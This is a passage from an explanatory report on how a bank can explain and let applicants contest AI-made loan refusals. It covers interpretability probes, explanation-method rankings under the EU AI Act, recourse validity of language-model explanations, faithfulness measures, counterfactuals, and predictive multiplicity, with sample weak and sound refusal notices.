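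Without the intervention, the lens is poor evidence of influence. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. When the researchers replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so the representation was present but made no difference to that task.

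A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. The model could break lines at the right width without any number appearing there, although it must have kept track of the length in some form. So if "foreign" did not appear while the loan agent read the payers' names, the bank could not conclude that the names did not affect the decision. The lens also works best for concepts that correspond to a single token, so it is less suited to a concept like "transfer to a relative", which takes several.

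Circuit tracing aims to reconstruct more of the path from input to output. Researchers use a simplified copy of the model to graph the internal features that contributed to its answer to one text. Because the graph describes the copy, they have to confirm its important links by intervening in the original model. Gurnee and colleagues recovered a short path with their lens. As Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 ranked at the top of the lens's output in successive layers, and interventions confirmed the sequence. In principle, the same approach could show whether a model derived the 45% from the applicant's figures.

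A lender that uses a model through a supplier's interface cannot apply these methods, because it can only send and receive text. The methods require access to the model's activations and, for most interventions, the ability to change them during the run. Analysing an open model instead would show only how that model handles the file. The supplier could do the analysis, as Gurnee and colleagues did on Anthropic's Claude models, but the lender would need a contract that provides for it and a lawful way to share the applicant's file.

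A bank that runs an open-weight model has the access it needs but no ready method. The experiments above mostly used short texts with a known intermediate step. A loan agent reads months of bank statements over several model calls, and nobody knows in advance which concepts might influence it.

### A ranking against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked ten common explanation methods by how well they could support the Act's duties. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as leaving out irrelevant factors, staying stable when the input changes slightly, and being short. They then decided which properties each article of the Act requires and weighted the scores accordingly.

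For Article 86, which concerns explanations to affected people, the overall score is the average of the scores for three groups of properties. The table shows the results of applying the paper's formula to its published scores for five of the methods.

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A score for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
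| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Scores from a simple model fitted around the case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first because Sovrano and colleagues give it a perfect score for faithfulness, but that score applies only to exact SHAP values. They acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful, and AlMarri and colleagues had to approximate because they were working with 21 facts. Sovrano and colleagues also assume a model with a fixed list of inputs, and their ranking includes no method for tracing an agent's steps or examining its activations.

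The scores are judgements based on published research. ChatGPT drafted them and the three researchers revised every one. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights barely changed the order of the methods, but they did not test changes to the 1-to-5 scores. The gaps below first place are small enough that a single point could change the order. The researchers do not present a high score as proof of compliance.

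The requirements of stability and brevity are an interpretation of Article 86, whose text mentions neither, and other lawyers may weigh them differently. Most of the lawyers State and colleagues questioned had a lower opinion of SHAP. A bank could reasonably use the ranking to choose a method for a scoring model, but it offers little guidance for an agent.

### What each level could tell the applicant

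The bank could use sentences like those below if its tests supported them. The first uses the invented refusal rates from the table of four versions, and the third assumes the bank runs its own model.

| Level | What the bank needs | What it could tell the applicant | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Many runs of edited files | "Your debts and your missed payments each made a refusal more likely. We cannot say reliably which counted more." | The effect of facts the bank did not vary |
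| Steps | A complete log | "Our figure of 900 euros includes a standing order of 100 euros to your sister." | Whether the model also reacted to something else in the file |
| Internal states | Access to the model's activations | "Neutralising the model's representation of gender did not measurably change how often it refused your application." | The effect of other representations, or of gender in a form the test missed |

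The bank should begin with the steps, because they are the easiest to check and an error in them affects everything else. If the standing order to the sister is not a debt, Shapley values for the original file would divide responsibility for a refusal based partly on a wrong figure. The applicant needs the bank to correct the figure and decide again before anyone calculates how much the debts counted.

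## Writing the explanation and testing whether it helps the person

Once the bank has checked its figures and tested which facts mattered, someone has to write to the applicant. The letter will probably be a few sentences long, so the writer has to leave out most of the findings. If the writer chooses badly, the letter can give a true reason, match the decision record and read well, but still lead the applicant to fix something that will not get them the loan.

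### One true reason out of two

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from American public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family from admission. Given the rules and the application, Google's Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brings its assets below $100,000 and applies again, it will be refused again, this time because of the home.

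Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing the request. The request has to stay the same because a person who asks for something else has not obtained what they wanted. For example, advice to apply for a different grant does not count as recourse for a student who needed the one they applied for.

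An explanation can fail this test when the refusal has several independent reasons. A reason here means a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal, whatever the other facts are. To be recourse-valid, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every such reason. In symbols,

RV(e) = 1 if and only if Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every R in R(x),

where e is the explanation, Δ is the set of facts it cites apart from those that define the request, x is the case, and R(x) is the collection of its reasons. Mathematicians call Δ a hitting set if it shares a member with every set in the collection.

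The condition follows from the definition of a reason. If Δ contains no facts from one of the reasons, that reason's facts stay unchanged and are enough for a refusal. If Δ contains at least one fact from every reason, the unchanged facts no longer guarantee a refusal, so some new values for the facts in Δ would lead to approval.

In the housing case, the two reasons are {assets} and {home}. Gemma cited only the assets, which belong to the first reason but not the second, so RV = 0. Citing both facts would have made RV = 1. Citing a single fact gives RV = 1 only if that fact belongs to every reason.

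The loan case has the same structure if a rules engine applies the bank's two limits. The first reason is {debt payments, net income}, because the ratio depends on both, and the second is {missed payments}. A letter that cites only the debt payments gives no recourse. If the applicant cut them by 100 euros, they would meet the 40% limit but still be refused because of the missed payments.

When an agent weighs the whole file, the bank has no exact rules to check, so it has to run the agent repeatedly. In the invented tests described earlier, the agent refused the loan in 60% of runs when the bank removed only the debts from the file, and in 10% when it removed both the debts and the missed payments. An applicant who received a letter mentioning only the debts, and who then paid them off, would therefore be more likely than not to be refused again.

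Arunkumar V also applies a stricter version of the test that excludes facts people cannot change, such as citizenship. Under this version, between 45% and 86% of the combinations of facts that led to a refusal for several reasons under the rules of three American benefit programmes left no way to qualify. These are shares of possible combinations, so they do not show how many real applicants are in this position. An honest letter to such an applicant would say that no change they can make will help.

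Missed payments lie between these cases. The applicant cannot undo them, but the bank counts only those from the past year. Arunkumar V treats a similar fact, a three-year bar on tenants evicted over drugs, as changeable because the bar expires. The bank's letter can treat missed payments the same way by giving the date when they will stop counting.

### Explanations from twenty language models

Arunkumar V tested how often language models write recourse-valid explanations. Programs made the decisions by applying written rules, and the models then explained the results, so the study does not test whether a model can report the reasons for its own decisions.

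Of the study's seven rule systems, three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to documents, code and computing resources. In six of the seven, citing one correct reason would not have been enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons. The exception was a set of rules for the code-hosting site GitHub, in which the reasons share a fact about the person's role.

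Arunkumar V drew 420 cases, with 30 refusals that had several reasons and 30 that had one for each system. Twenty models explained cases from this set, explaining each case five times per prompt. The standard prompt contained the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. The models produced 141,750 explanations across all the prompts. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. In a sample of 200 explanations labelled by hand, the human labels led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

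The table gives the range of scores within each group of models for the refusals with several reasons.

| Models | Recourse-valid, standard prompt | Recourse-valid when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% | 96–99% |

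Refusals with several reasons remain a problem even for a bank that uses one of the best models. Every group of models did worse as the number of reasons rose. With the standard prompt, the commercial models averaged 99% on refusals with two reasons and 84% on those with four or more. The small open models fell from 59% to 12%. Only 34 cases had four or more reasons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

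Turning on extended reasoning raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. Without the rules, the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

#### Why checking the reasons is not enough

The usual check on an explanation is whether its reasons are correct. On public housing, 99% of the small open models' explanations named a rule that had fired, but only 20% of the explanations were recourse-valid.

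Arunkumar V measured how well such a check separates explanations that give recourse from those that do not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check scored 0.93 on the small open models' explanations of refusals with one reason, but 0.49 across all twenty models when refusals had several reasons. The hitting-set condition predicts this result, since one true reason is all the person needs when a refusal has a single reason, but only part of what they need when it has several.

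Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty. When Arunkumar V asked three of them whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated good explanations from bad only slightly better than chance (0.56 to 0.62). Asking whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved worked much better. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A bank could therefore use such a judge, but it would first have to compare the judge's answers with exact ones from a rules engine. A bank that has such an engine can check the letters directly, without a judge.

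#### Asking for every reason

Asking the model, in one added sentence of the prompt, to name every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations also became longer, and for ten of the 11 small models a larger share of the cited facts had nothing to do with the refusal. Asking the model what the person should change did not help the three small models that Arunkumar V tested.

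The same three models did best when the prompt listed all the reasons, which a program had worked out from the rules. They averaged 95%, compared with 23% to 40% under the standard prompt. The bank should therefore have its rules engine produce the reasons and leave only the wording to the language model.

Arunkumar V points out that a letter can follow the American guidance of giving no more than four reasons and still leave the applicant without recourse. If five rules each require a refusal and the letter lists only four, an applicant who fixes those four problems will be refused again because of the fifth. A bank that does not want to list every reason should at least say that there are others.

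#### Advice that works as written

Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision, even if the explanation suggests a different change. For example, a letter might tell the loan applicant to reduce their debt payments to 850 euros and wait until the missed payments are more than a year old. The letter cites the right facts, but the ratio would still be too high, at 42.5%.

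Arunkumar V therefore had a program make the exact changes that explanations proposed and rerun the rules. When the three small models had to state what the person should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations contained a definite proposal, but the proposed change led to approval in only 17% to 21%. Between 25% and 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. The advice worked about 60% of the time in the recourse-valid explanations and almost never in the others.

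In a test of 13 models writing directly to the person, the advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, and 37% to 95% were recourse-valid. These figures are less certain than the others because a language model extracted the proposed changes and nobody checked its output by hand. The bank can avoid giving advice that doesn't work by running each piece through its rules engine before it sends the letter.

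### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A letter that helps the applicant must still be faithful to the decision. Researchers have several accepted measures of faithfulness, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these can rank the same explanations in opposite order.

In one example, a model gives an outcome a score of 20 when four facts are present. Three explanations each pick out two facts as the most important. One way to test an explanation is to keep only its two facts and see how much of the score remains. Another is to remove them and see how far the score falls.

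| Explanation | Most important facts | Score with only these facts | Score without these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

B does better than C on the first test, called sufficiency, because B's facts preserve more of the score (7 against 6). C does better on the second, called comprehensiveness, because the score falls further without its facts (to 1 instead of 5). A third measure, infidelity, compares the number an explanation assigns to each fact with the change in the score when only that fact is removed. A does best on this measure because its numbers (12, 3, 2 and 1) match those changes exactly.

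Each of the three measures correctly tests a different meaning of "these facts were the reason": that the facts were enough for the outcome, that the outcome depended on them, or that each contributed a certain amount. In the rules engine, "your debts were too high" passes the sufficiency test perfectly, because high debts alone lead to a refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test completely, because the missed payments would have led to the same refusal without the debts.

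Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine the choice of measure. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. It then lists the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

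The choice of reference applicant can change which reason comes first. Suppose a scorecard adds one risk point for each percentage point of the debt ratio and seven for each missed payment. The loan applicant, who has a debt ratio of 45% and three missed payments, would get a different first reason with each of two possible references.

| Reference applicant | Points from debts | Points from missed payments | First reason |
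|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 20%, no missed payments | 45 − 20 = 25 | 3 × 7 = 21 | Debts |
| Ratio of 40%, one missed payment | 45 − 40 = 5 | 2 × 7 = 14 | Missed payments |

The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a reference well above the approval threshold, although the procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them, and it is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. An example in the commentary on Regulation B supports a reference close to the threshold, because it compares an applicant with others who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

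The purpose of the notice does not determine how to treat facts that act together. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either fact in the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

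Ranking facts by what happens when each one changes alone would solve that problem, but the loan applicant's notice would then omit both the debts and the missed payments. Either is enough for a refusal, so changing only one would not change the decision. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. When a refusal follows fixed rules, the bank can avoid ranking by naming every reason and stating that each was enough on its own.

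### Language models as narrators of scores

A bank with a conventional scoring model may have SHAP scores instead of rules. An applicant cannot do much with a score such as +0.135, so some researchers give the scores to a language model to write the explanation. Research on these systems shows that the model needs the correct scores and that someone has to check how it uses them.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three commercial models had to rank the facts behind predictions for 500 American loans. When the prompt contained the correct ranking, they reproduced it with only one mistake in 3,000 runs, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a name.

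Without the ranking, the models had to infer from the application which four facts had mattered most. On average, between 6% and 23% of their choices were correct, depending on the language model and the scoring model. Picking four of the 24 facts at random would give about 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between 18% and 52%. The models tested, such as GPT-4-turbo, are now old, but a newer one would also have to guess how the score was produced without access to the scoring model. A bank should therefore not ask a language model to explain a score from the application alone.

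Geng and colleagues asked only for lists, and copying a list is easier than writing sentences about it. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) examined a written explanation for someone with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Their scoring system put the chance of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. They gave Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, the four most important factors and whether each raised or lowered the risk.

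The resulting text cited the applicant's age, income, home ownership and business plans as negative factors, and never mentioned the size of the loan. According to the scores, age, income and plans had all reduced the risk, and age was not among the four factors in the prompt. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the model relied on general beliefs about credit, such as that ventures are risky, instead of the scores it was given.

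This is one case with a very small model, so it does not show how often such errors occur. The scores were also not very stable. Across 100 applications, income raised the risk about as often as it lowered it, so any statement about the direction of its effect needs particular care. But the explanation was fluent enough to pass a casual reading, and Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught the error.

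- **Membership:** every factor in the text was among those in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the text and the scores agree on whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the most important factor.

If a text fails, the bank should instead send a standard letter filled in by software. The checks need few resources, but they do not test for recourse. A letter that correctly cites the loan applicant's missed payments as a reason but leaves out the debts could pass all three. The bank would need to add a fourth check based on the hitting-set condition.

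#### Differences between social groups

A language model may also write better explanations for some people than for others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions, 100 each from data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. The prediction models did not use sex, age, race or other protected characteristics, so the researchers could look for differences that arose in writing the explanations.

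The language model generated each explanation under three conditions. The first prompt included the person's real characteristics, such as their sex. The second left them out. The third gave a false value, such as "male" for a woman, and kept everything else the same. If explanations for men and women still differ when the prompt omits sex, the difference must come from other information about them. If changing only the stated sex changes the explanation, the model is responding to sex itself.

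Van den Bulck and colleagues found significant differences in all four datasets and with all five models. Some groups received more false statements because their files more often contained values that led the models to write something plausible but wrong. Using a more accurate model removed this difference.

The second problem arose when the models knew a person's protected characteristics. If the person belonged to a group that has historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse results, the models explained less or described the case more negatively. Leaving the characteristics out of the prompt mostly solved this. Some comparisons rest on very few people, since only two of the 100 German applicants were not foreign workers.

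The bank should therefore remove the applicant's name, sex and age before a language model writes the letter, unless the explanation needs them. It also has to compare finished letters across groups, because other information can still trigger false statements. An audit of the loan decisions alone would miss both problems.

### How readers can misread a counterfactual

A counterfactual can be easy to misread even when it is true, although it looks like the most helpful thing to put in a letter. For example, an applicant could easily misread this sentence, which is true under the bank's two rules: "If your debt payments had been 800 euros and you had missed at most one payment, we would have approved the loan."

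Applicants might take the two conditions in the explanation as alternatives and meet only one. They might read an explanation of a past decision as a promise about the next application, although the bank may have changed its policy by then. They might also assume that only these changes would work, when a higher income would help as much as lower debts. They might even take the explanation as proof that the bank was entitled to refuse.

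Every counterfactual also assumes that all else stays equal, which is a problem because real changes have side effects. The family in the housing example could sell its home, but the money from the sale might push its assets further above the limit. Arunkumar V's test would miss this because it treats the two facts as if the family could change each independently.

Counterfactuals are not always more useful than plain reasons. Arunkumar V cites user studies of refusals made for a single reason, in which people given reason codes obtained a better decision as often as those given counterfactuals.

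Arunkumar V had six language models play the reader of refusals that had several reasons. Each model read about 120 refusals and chose which facts it would change. The models' choices dealt with every reason in only 1% to 4% of trials when the explanation gave one correct reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when it gave them all. Language models are a poor substitute for people, and Arunkumar V does not present these results as evidence about human readers. But a bank could easily run the same test with real applicants by showing them a draft letter, asking what they would change before applying again, and entering their answers in the rules engine.

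The bank could also attach an explanation card, a short form with fixed headings that explains how to read the counterfactual. A card for the loan might look like this.

| Heading | Entry | Misreading it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes needed | Both: debt payments of no more than 40% of income, and no more than one missed payment in the past year | One of the two is enough |
| Other ways | At your current debt payments, an income of 2,250 euros would also meet the first limit | Only lower debts would help |
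| Assumptions | Your other circumstances and our lending policy stay the same | The bank has promised a loan |
| What this does not cover | Whether our figures or our decision were correct | The refusal must have been right |

A card always puts the conditions in the same place, and an empty field shows the bank what it has forgotten to explain. But the card adds no new findings and makes the letter longer, and applicants may not read it, so the bank should test the letter with and without the card.

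### A weak notice and a sound one

The two notices below are written for a case in which a language model extracts the applicant's debts from the bank statements, the credit bureau reports the missed payments, and a rules engine applies the two limits. Every sentence in the weak notice is true.

| Weak notice | Comment |
|---|---|
| "We are unable to offer you a loan at this time." | "At this time" suggests that a later application might succeed, but gives no date. |
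| "We based this decision on an automated assessment of your income, debts and payment history." | This would be true of every applicant. It also hides the second reason, because it does not reveal what the bank found in the payment history. |
| "Your debt payments are 45% of your income, and our limit is 40%." | The figures are specific and correct, but the applicant cannot see which payments the bank counted. |
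| "Reducing them by 100 euros a month would bring you within this limit." | The applicant will probably take this as advice, follow it and receive another refusal because of the missed payments. |

The sound notice uses the figures from the decision record and covers both reasons.

| Sound notice | Comment |
|---|---|
| "On 14 September 2026 we refused your application for a loan of 6,000 euros. Software made this decision, and no employee reviewed it." | The applicant learns who or what decided, which affects their legal rights. |
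| "There were two reasons. Each was enough on its own." | This is the most important sentence for recourse, because it warns the applicant that fixing one problem will not be enough. |
| "First, your debt payments are 900 euros a month, which is 45% of your net income of 2,000 euros. Our limit is 40%. We counted a car loan (420 euros), a personal loan (380 euros) and a standing order (100 euros)." | The list lets the applicant notice that the standing order is the transfer to their sister. |
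| "Second, a credit bureau reports that you missed payments in January, February and March 2026. We refuse a loan if someone has missed two or more payments in the past year." | The applicant can compare the months with their own records and knows where the bank got them. |
| "We did not take your hospital letter into account, because our rules make no exception for illness." | The applicant might otherwise assume that the bank had considered the letter and rejected it. |
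| "Lower debt payments alone would not have changed the decision. From 1 March 2027, only one of these missed payments will be less than a year old. If you have missed no others and your debt payments are no more than 40% of your income, neither rule will prevent a loan." | The advice deals with both reasons, and the bank can run it through the rules engine before sending the letter. |
| "This is not a promise of a loan, and our rules may change." | This limits the advice to what the bank can know today. |
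| "If a figure is wrong, or if you would like an employee to review the decision, please reply to this letter." | The applicant has a way to challenge the decision. |

The sound notice is much longer, but everything in it either gives the applicant a fact to check or helps them decide what to do next. If the bank has to shorten the notice, it should keep the statement that each reason was enough on its own.

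A bank whose agent weighed the whole file could not use that statement, because no rule guarantees a refusal. It would have to report the results of its repeat runs instead: "We tested your application again with the same system. When we lowered your debts but kept the missed payments, the system still refused the application in 12 of 20 tests. When we also removed the missed payments, it refused in 2 of 20."

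## What a person needs in order to contest the decision

The applicant writes back to say that their March payment arrived on time, but that the bank booked it to the wrong account and reported it as missed. They also say that the bank ignored the hospital letter, which covers January and February. They are claiming that the bank was wrong to refuse the loan in September, not asking how to qualify next time.

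A challenge of this kind is called contestation. A person who seeks recourse instead accepts the refusal as correct and changes something to get a different decision later. For example, an applicant who waits until the missed payments are a year old has accepted the bank's record of them. Recourse also suits the bank better, because it can give good advice with little trouble, while information that supports a challenge may force it to admit a mistake.

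The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions but does not specify what they need to use it. Researchers have proposed giving them an explanation of how the model decided, separate evidence that the decision was wrong, and a justification under the rules that bind the bank.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision, which includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. They distinguish information that shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should follow (the triggering standard), from information that is enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard and find that the value of a counterfactual explanation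 depends on what went wrong.

| Ground of challenge | Example | How far a counterfactual helps |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A candidate would have got an interview if they had been white | It can be enough on its own |
| The pattern does not fit this person | A health model misjudges someone with a rare condition | It helps a person who knows why the pattern fails |
| Wrong data | A bank refuses a mortgage because of an incorrect debt ratio | It exposes the error only by luck |

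Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting a decision when the objection is discrimination, because the counterfactual does not have to describe the smallest change that would have altered the result. A candidate who would have been given an interview if they were white can object to that, even if one more year of experience would also have secured it. But a bank or employer that writes its letters for recourse, to help people get a different result next time, will mention things they can change. That usually excludes the characteristics on which discrimination is based. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both recourse and contestation.

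The number of counterfactuals to check also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a candidate who differs from the applicant only in race, and one who differs only in gender, but accept one who differs in both. With one alternative value for each of k characteristics, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

Huang and Grote give an example of a pattern that does not fit the individual. A model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet identifies the inference he should dispute, but he needs medical knowledge to dispute it. The applicant similarly needs the hospital letter. The bank treats missed payments as a sign that someone may not repay,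 and the letter explains why January and February were different. A counterfactual could direct the applicant to the missed payments, but it could not provide that explanation.

A counterfactual is nearly useless for catching the mistake about the March payment. Suppose the bank writes, "If you had missed at most one payment, you would have met our second limit." The applicant knows that they missed two, so they have no reason to suspect that the bank counted a third. A list of the months the bank counted as missed would show them the mistake immediately. Huang and Grote also recommend that banks check the recorded data with the person directly.

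Since many counterfactuals are true of any decision, a bank could pick the ones least likely to cause it trouble. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They acknowledge that each answer reveals something about the model and perhaps about other people's data, that case workers are expensive, and that well-informed applicants could learn to game the system. They leave open how much of this is tolerable.

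Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, argues that post-hoc explanations only approximate complex models and are too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions, so only interpretable models should make decisions without a human. This objection is stronger against attribution scores than against counterfactuals, which the bank can test by running the agent on the changed file.

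### Evidence that the decision was wrong

Even an accurate explanation may not show whether a decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a model on German credit data. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have granted the same applicant 1,382. Asking for more money should not make approval easier, so the model is probably wrong about one of the two loans. But the mistake might be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct. They also prove similar results for two other common types of explanation.

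The disagreement with Huang and Grote is smaller than it looks, because the two papers apply different standards. The odd result about the larger loan would be a good reason to review the case, but Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision.

They start from the bank's own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with facts x repays, and τ the minimum probability the bank accepts. On those facts, the correct decision is to approve if

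p(x) > τ.

The bank knows neither p nor, always, x. It uses a model's estimate p̂ and the facts on file, x̃, and approves if

p̂(x̃) > τ.

The decision can therefore go wrong because the recorded facts are false, the estimate is wrong, or x leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a type of evidence for each error. They hold the bank to its own standards, so the applicant cannot use their framework to argue that the bank's threshold is too strict.

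#### False facts

An applicant needs to see the data the bank used in order to find errors in it, and needs limited access to the model to test corrections. If the applicant proves that a recorded fact is false, and the model reaches a different decision with the true one, the bank must either concede the error or doubt its model.

The condition that the decision must change is a serious obstacle in the loan case. The table shows what the bank's two written limits require after different corrections.

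| Correction | Debt ratio | Missed payments that count | Result under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 3 | Refuse on both grounds |
| March payment corrected | 45% | 2 | Refuse on both grounds |
| March payment corrected, letter accepted | 45% | 0 | Refuse because of the debts |
| March payment corrected, transfer to sister removed from the debts | 40% | 2 | Refuse because of the missed payments |
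| Letter accepted, transfer removed | 40% | 1 | Neither rule requires a refusal |

The applicant is right about March, but even if the bank accepts both complaints, it will still refuse the loan because of the debts. The applicant could win only by challenging the transfer to their sister, which the bank counted as debt. They have not mentioned this transfer, and they will learn that it was counted only if the bank lists the payments it treated as debt.

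Correcting the March payment still has some value. If it is no longer counted as missed, then from 1 February 2027 the applicant will have only one missed payment in the past year, a month earlier than the bank's notice said. A successful challenge on one point can therefore improve their recourse.

The result is less clear if an agent weighed the whole file. Correcting the March payment might reduce its refusals from 18 in 20 runs to 14. The proof by Freiesleben and colleagues assumes a model that gives one answer for each set of facts, so it doesn't settle whether such a drop is enough. A loan officer should decide the case afresh on the corrected facts.

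#### Facts the system left out

The hospital letter is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that would change the decision if the model used them. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, then considers earlier drafts of the text that the student produces. Freiesleben and colleagues want automated decisions to be open to new evidence in the same way. They appeal to the principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence, and prove that, with the best possible models, using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models can do worse with more information, so the proof supports letting people submit evidence but doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well.

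A rules engine with no field for illness left the letter out, but the free-form agent took it into account and recorded two payments as explained. Given that record, a complaint that the bank "ignored" the letter would fail. The applicant would have to argue that the agent gave the letter too little weight. No formula determines how much weight is enough, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate it.

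The law may prevent the bank from considering the letter. The applicant could explicitly consent to the use of their health data when they complain, but consent may not be enough for applications under the new consumer credit rules.

### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to learn whether other, equally good models would have produced a different decision. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that have the same overall accuracy but reach different decisions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

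Suppose the bank uses a scoring model and trains 20 equally accurate versions, of which 14 refuse the applicant and six approve. If approval is correct, 14 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, six are. The chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant is therefore at least

min(14/20, 6/20) = 30%.

The 30% figure shows that the result depended on a choice the bank cannot defend on grounds of accuracy. That is a good reason for a review but not enough for a reversal. The figure does not mean that the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing was correct, the bank's model was among the 14 that got it right.

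In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues recommend that providers measure such conflicts for each person and give the results to the organisations that use the system, so that humans can examine the disputed cases. They argue that this would help providers comply with the AI Act, which they read as requiring accuracy reports for specific persons as well as for whole datasets.

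Similarly accurate models may disagree about the same person less often than the theory allows. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and found that similarly accurate models agreed far more often than the worst case would suggest. It also found that giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigned was an effective way to handle the remaining conflicts. A bank that did the same would approve anyone whom at least one good model approved, and would probably have more defaults.

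A bank that rents a language model cannot retrain it 20 times, but it can run the file through agents built on other models, provided it has checked that they are about equally accurate. Running one agent repeatedly only measures how much that agent's own results vary. Agreement between the agents would be weak evidence that the refusal was right, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, they might all count the transfer to the sister as a loan repayment. Disagreement is more useful because, if one agent classifies that payment as a family transfer, a loan officer knows which line of the bank statements to check.

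Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals are demanding for organisations. A lender would have to train several models that all meet strict standards of fairness and accountability, access to data and models could expose trade secrets, and answering every submission takes time. They argue, however, that the right to contest is meaningless without this information, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

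They also argue that the GDPR may already give people these rights, since it lets them express their point of view and entitles them to an explanation, which could include query access and the extent of disagreement between models. That reading goes well beyond what the CJEU required in the Austrian credit case. A bank with a limited budget should begin with a full list of the facts it used and a way for applicants to submit documents, because these are the cheapest parts of the proposal and would help this applicant most.

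### A justification instead of an explanation

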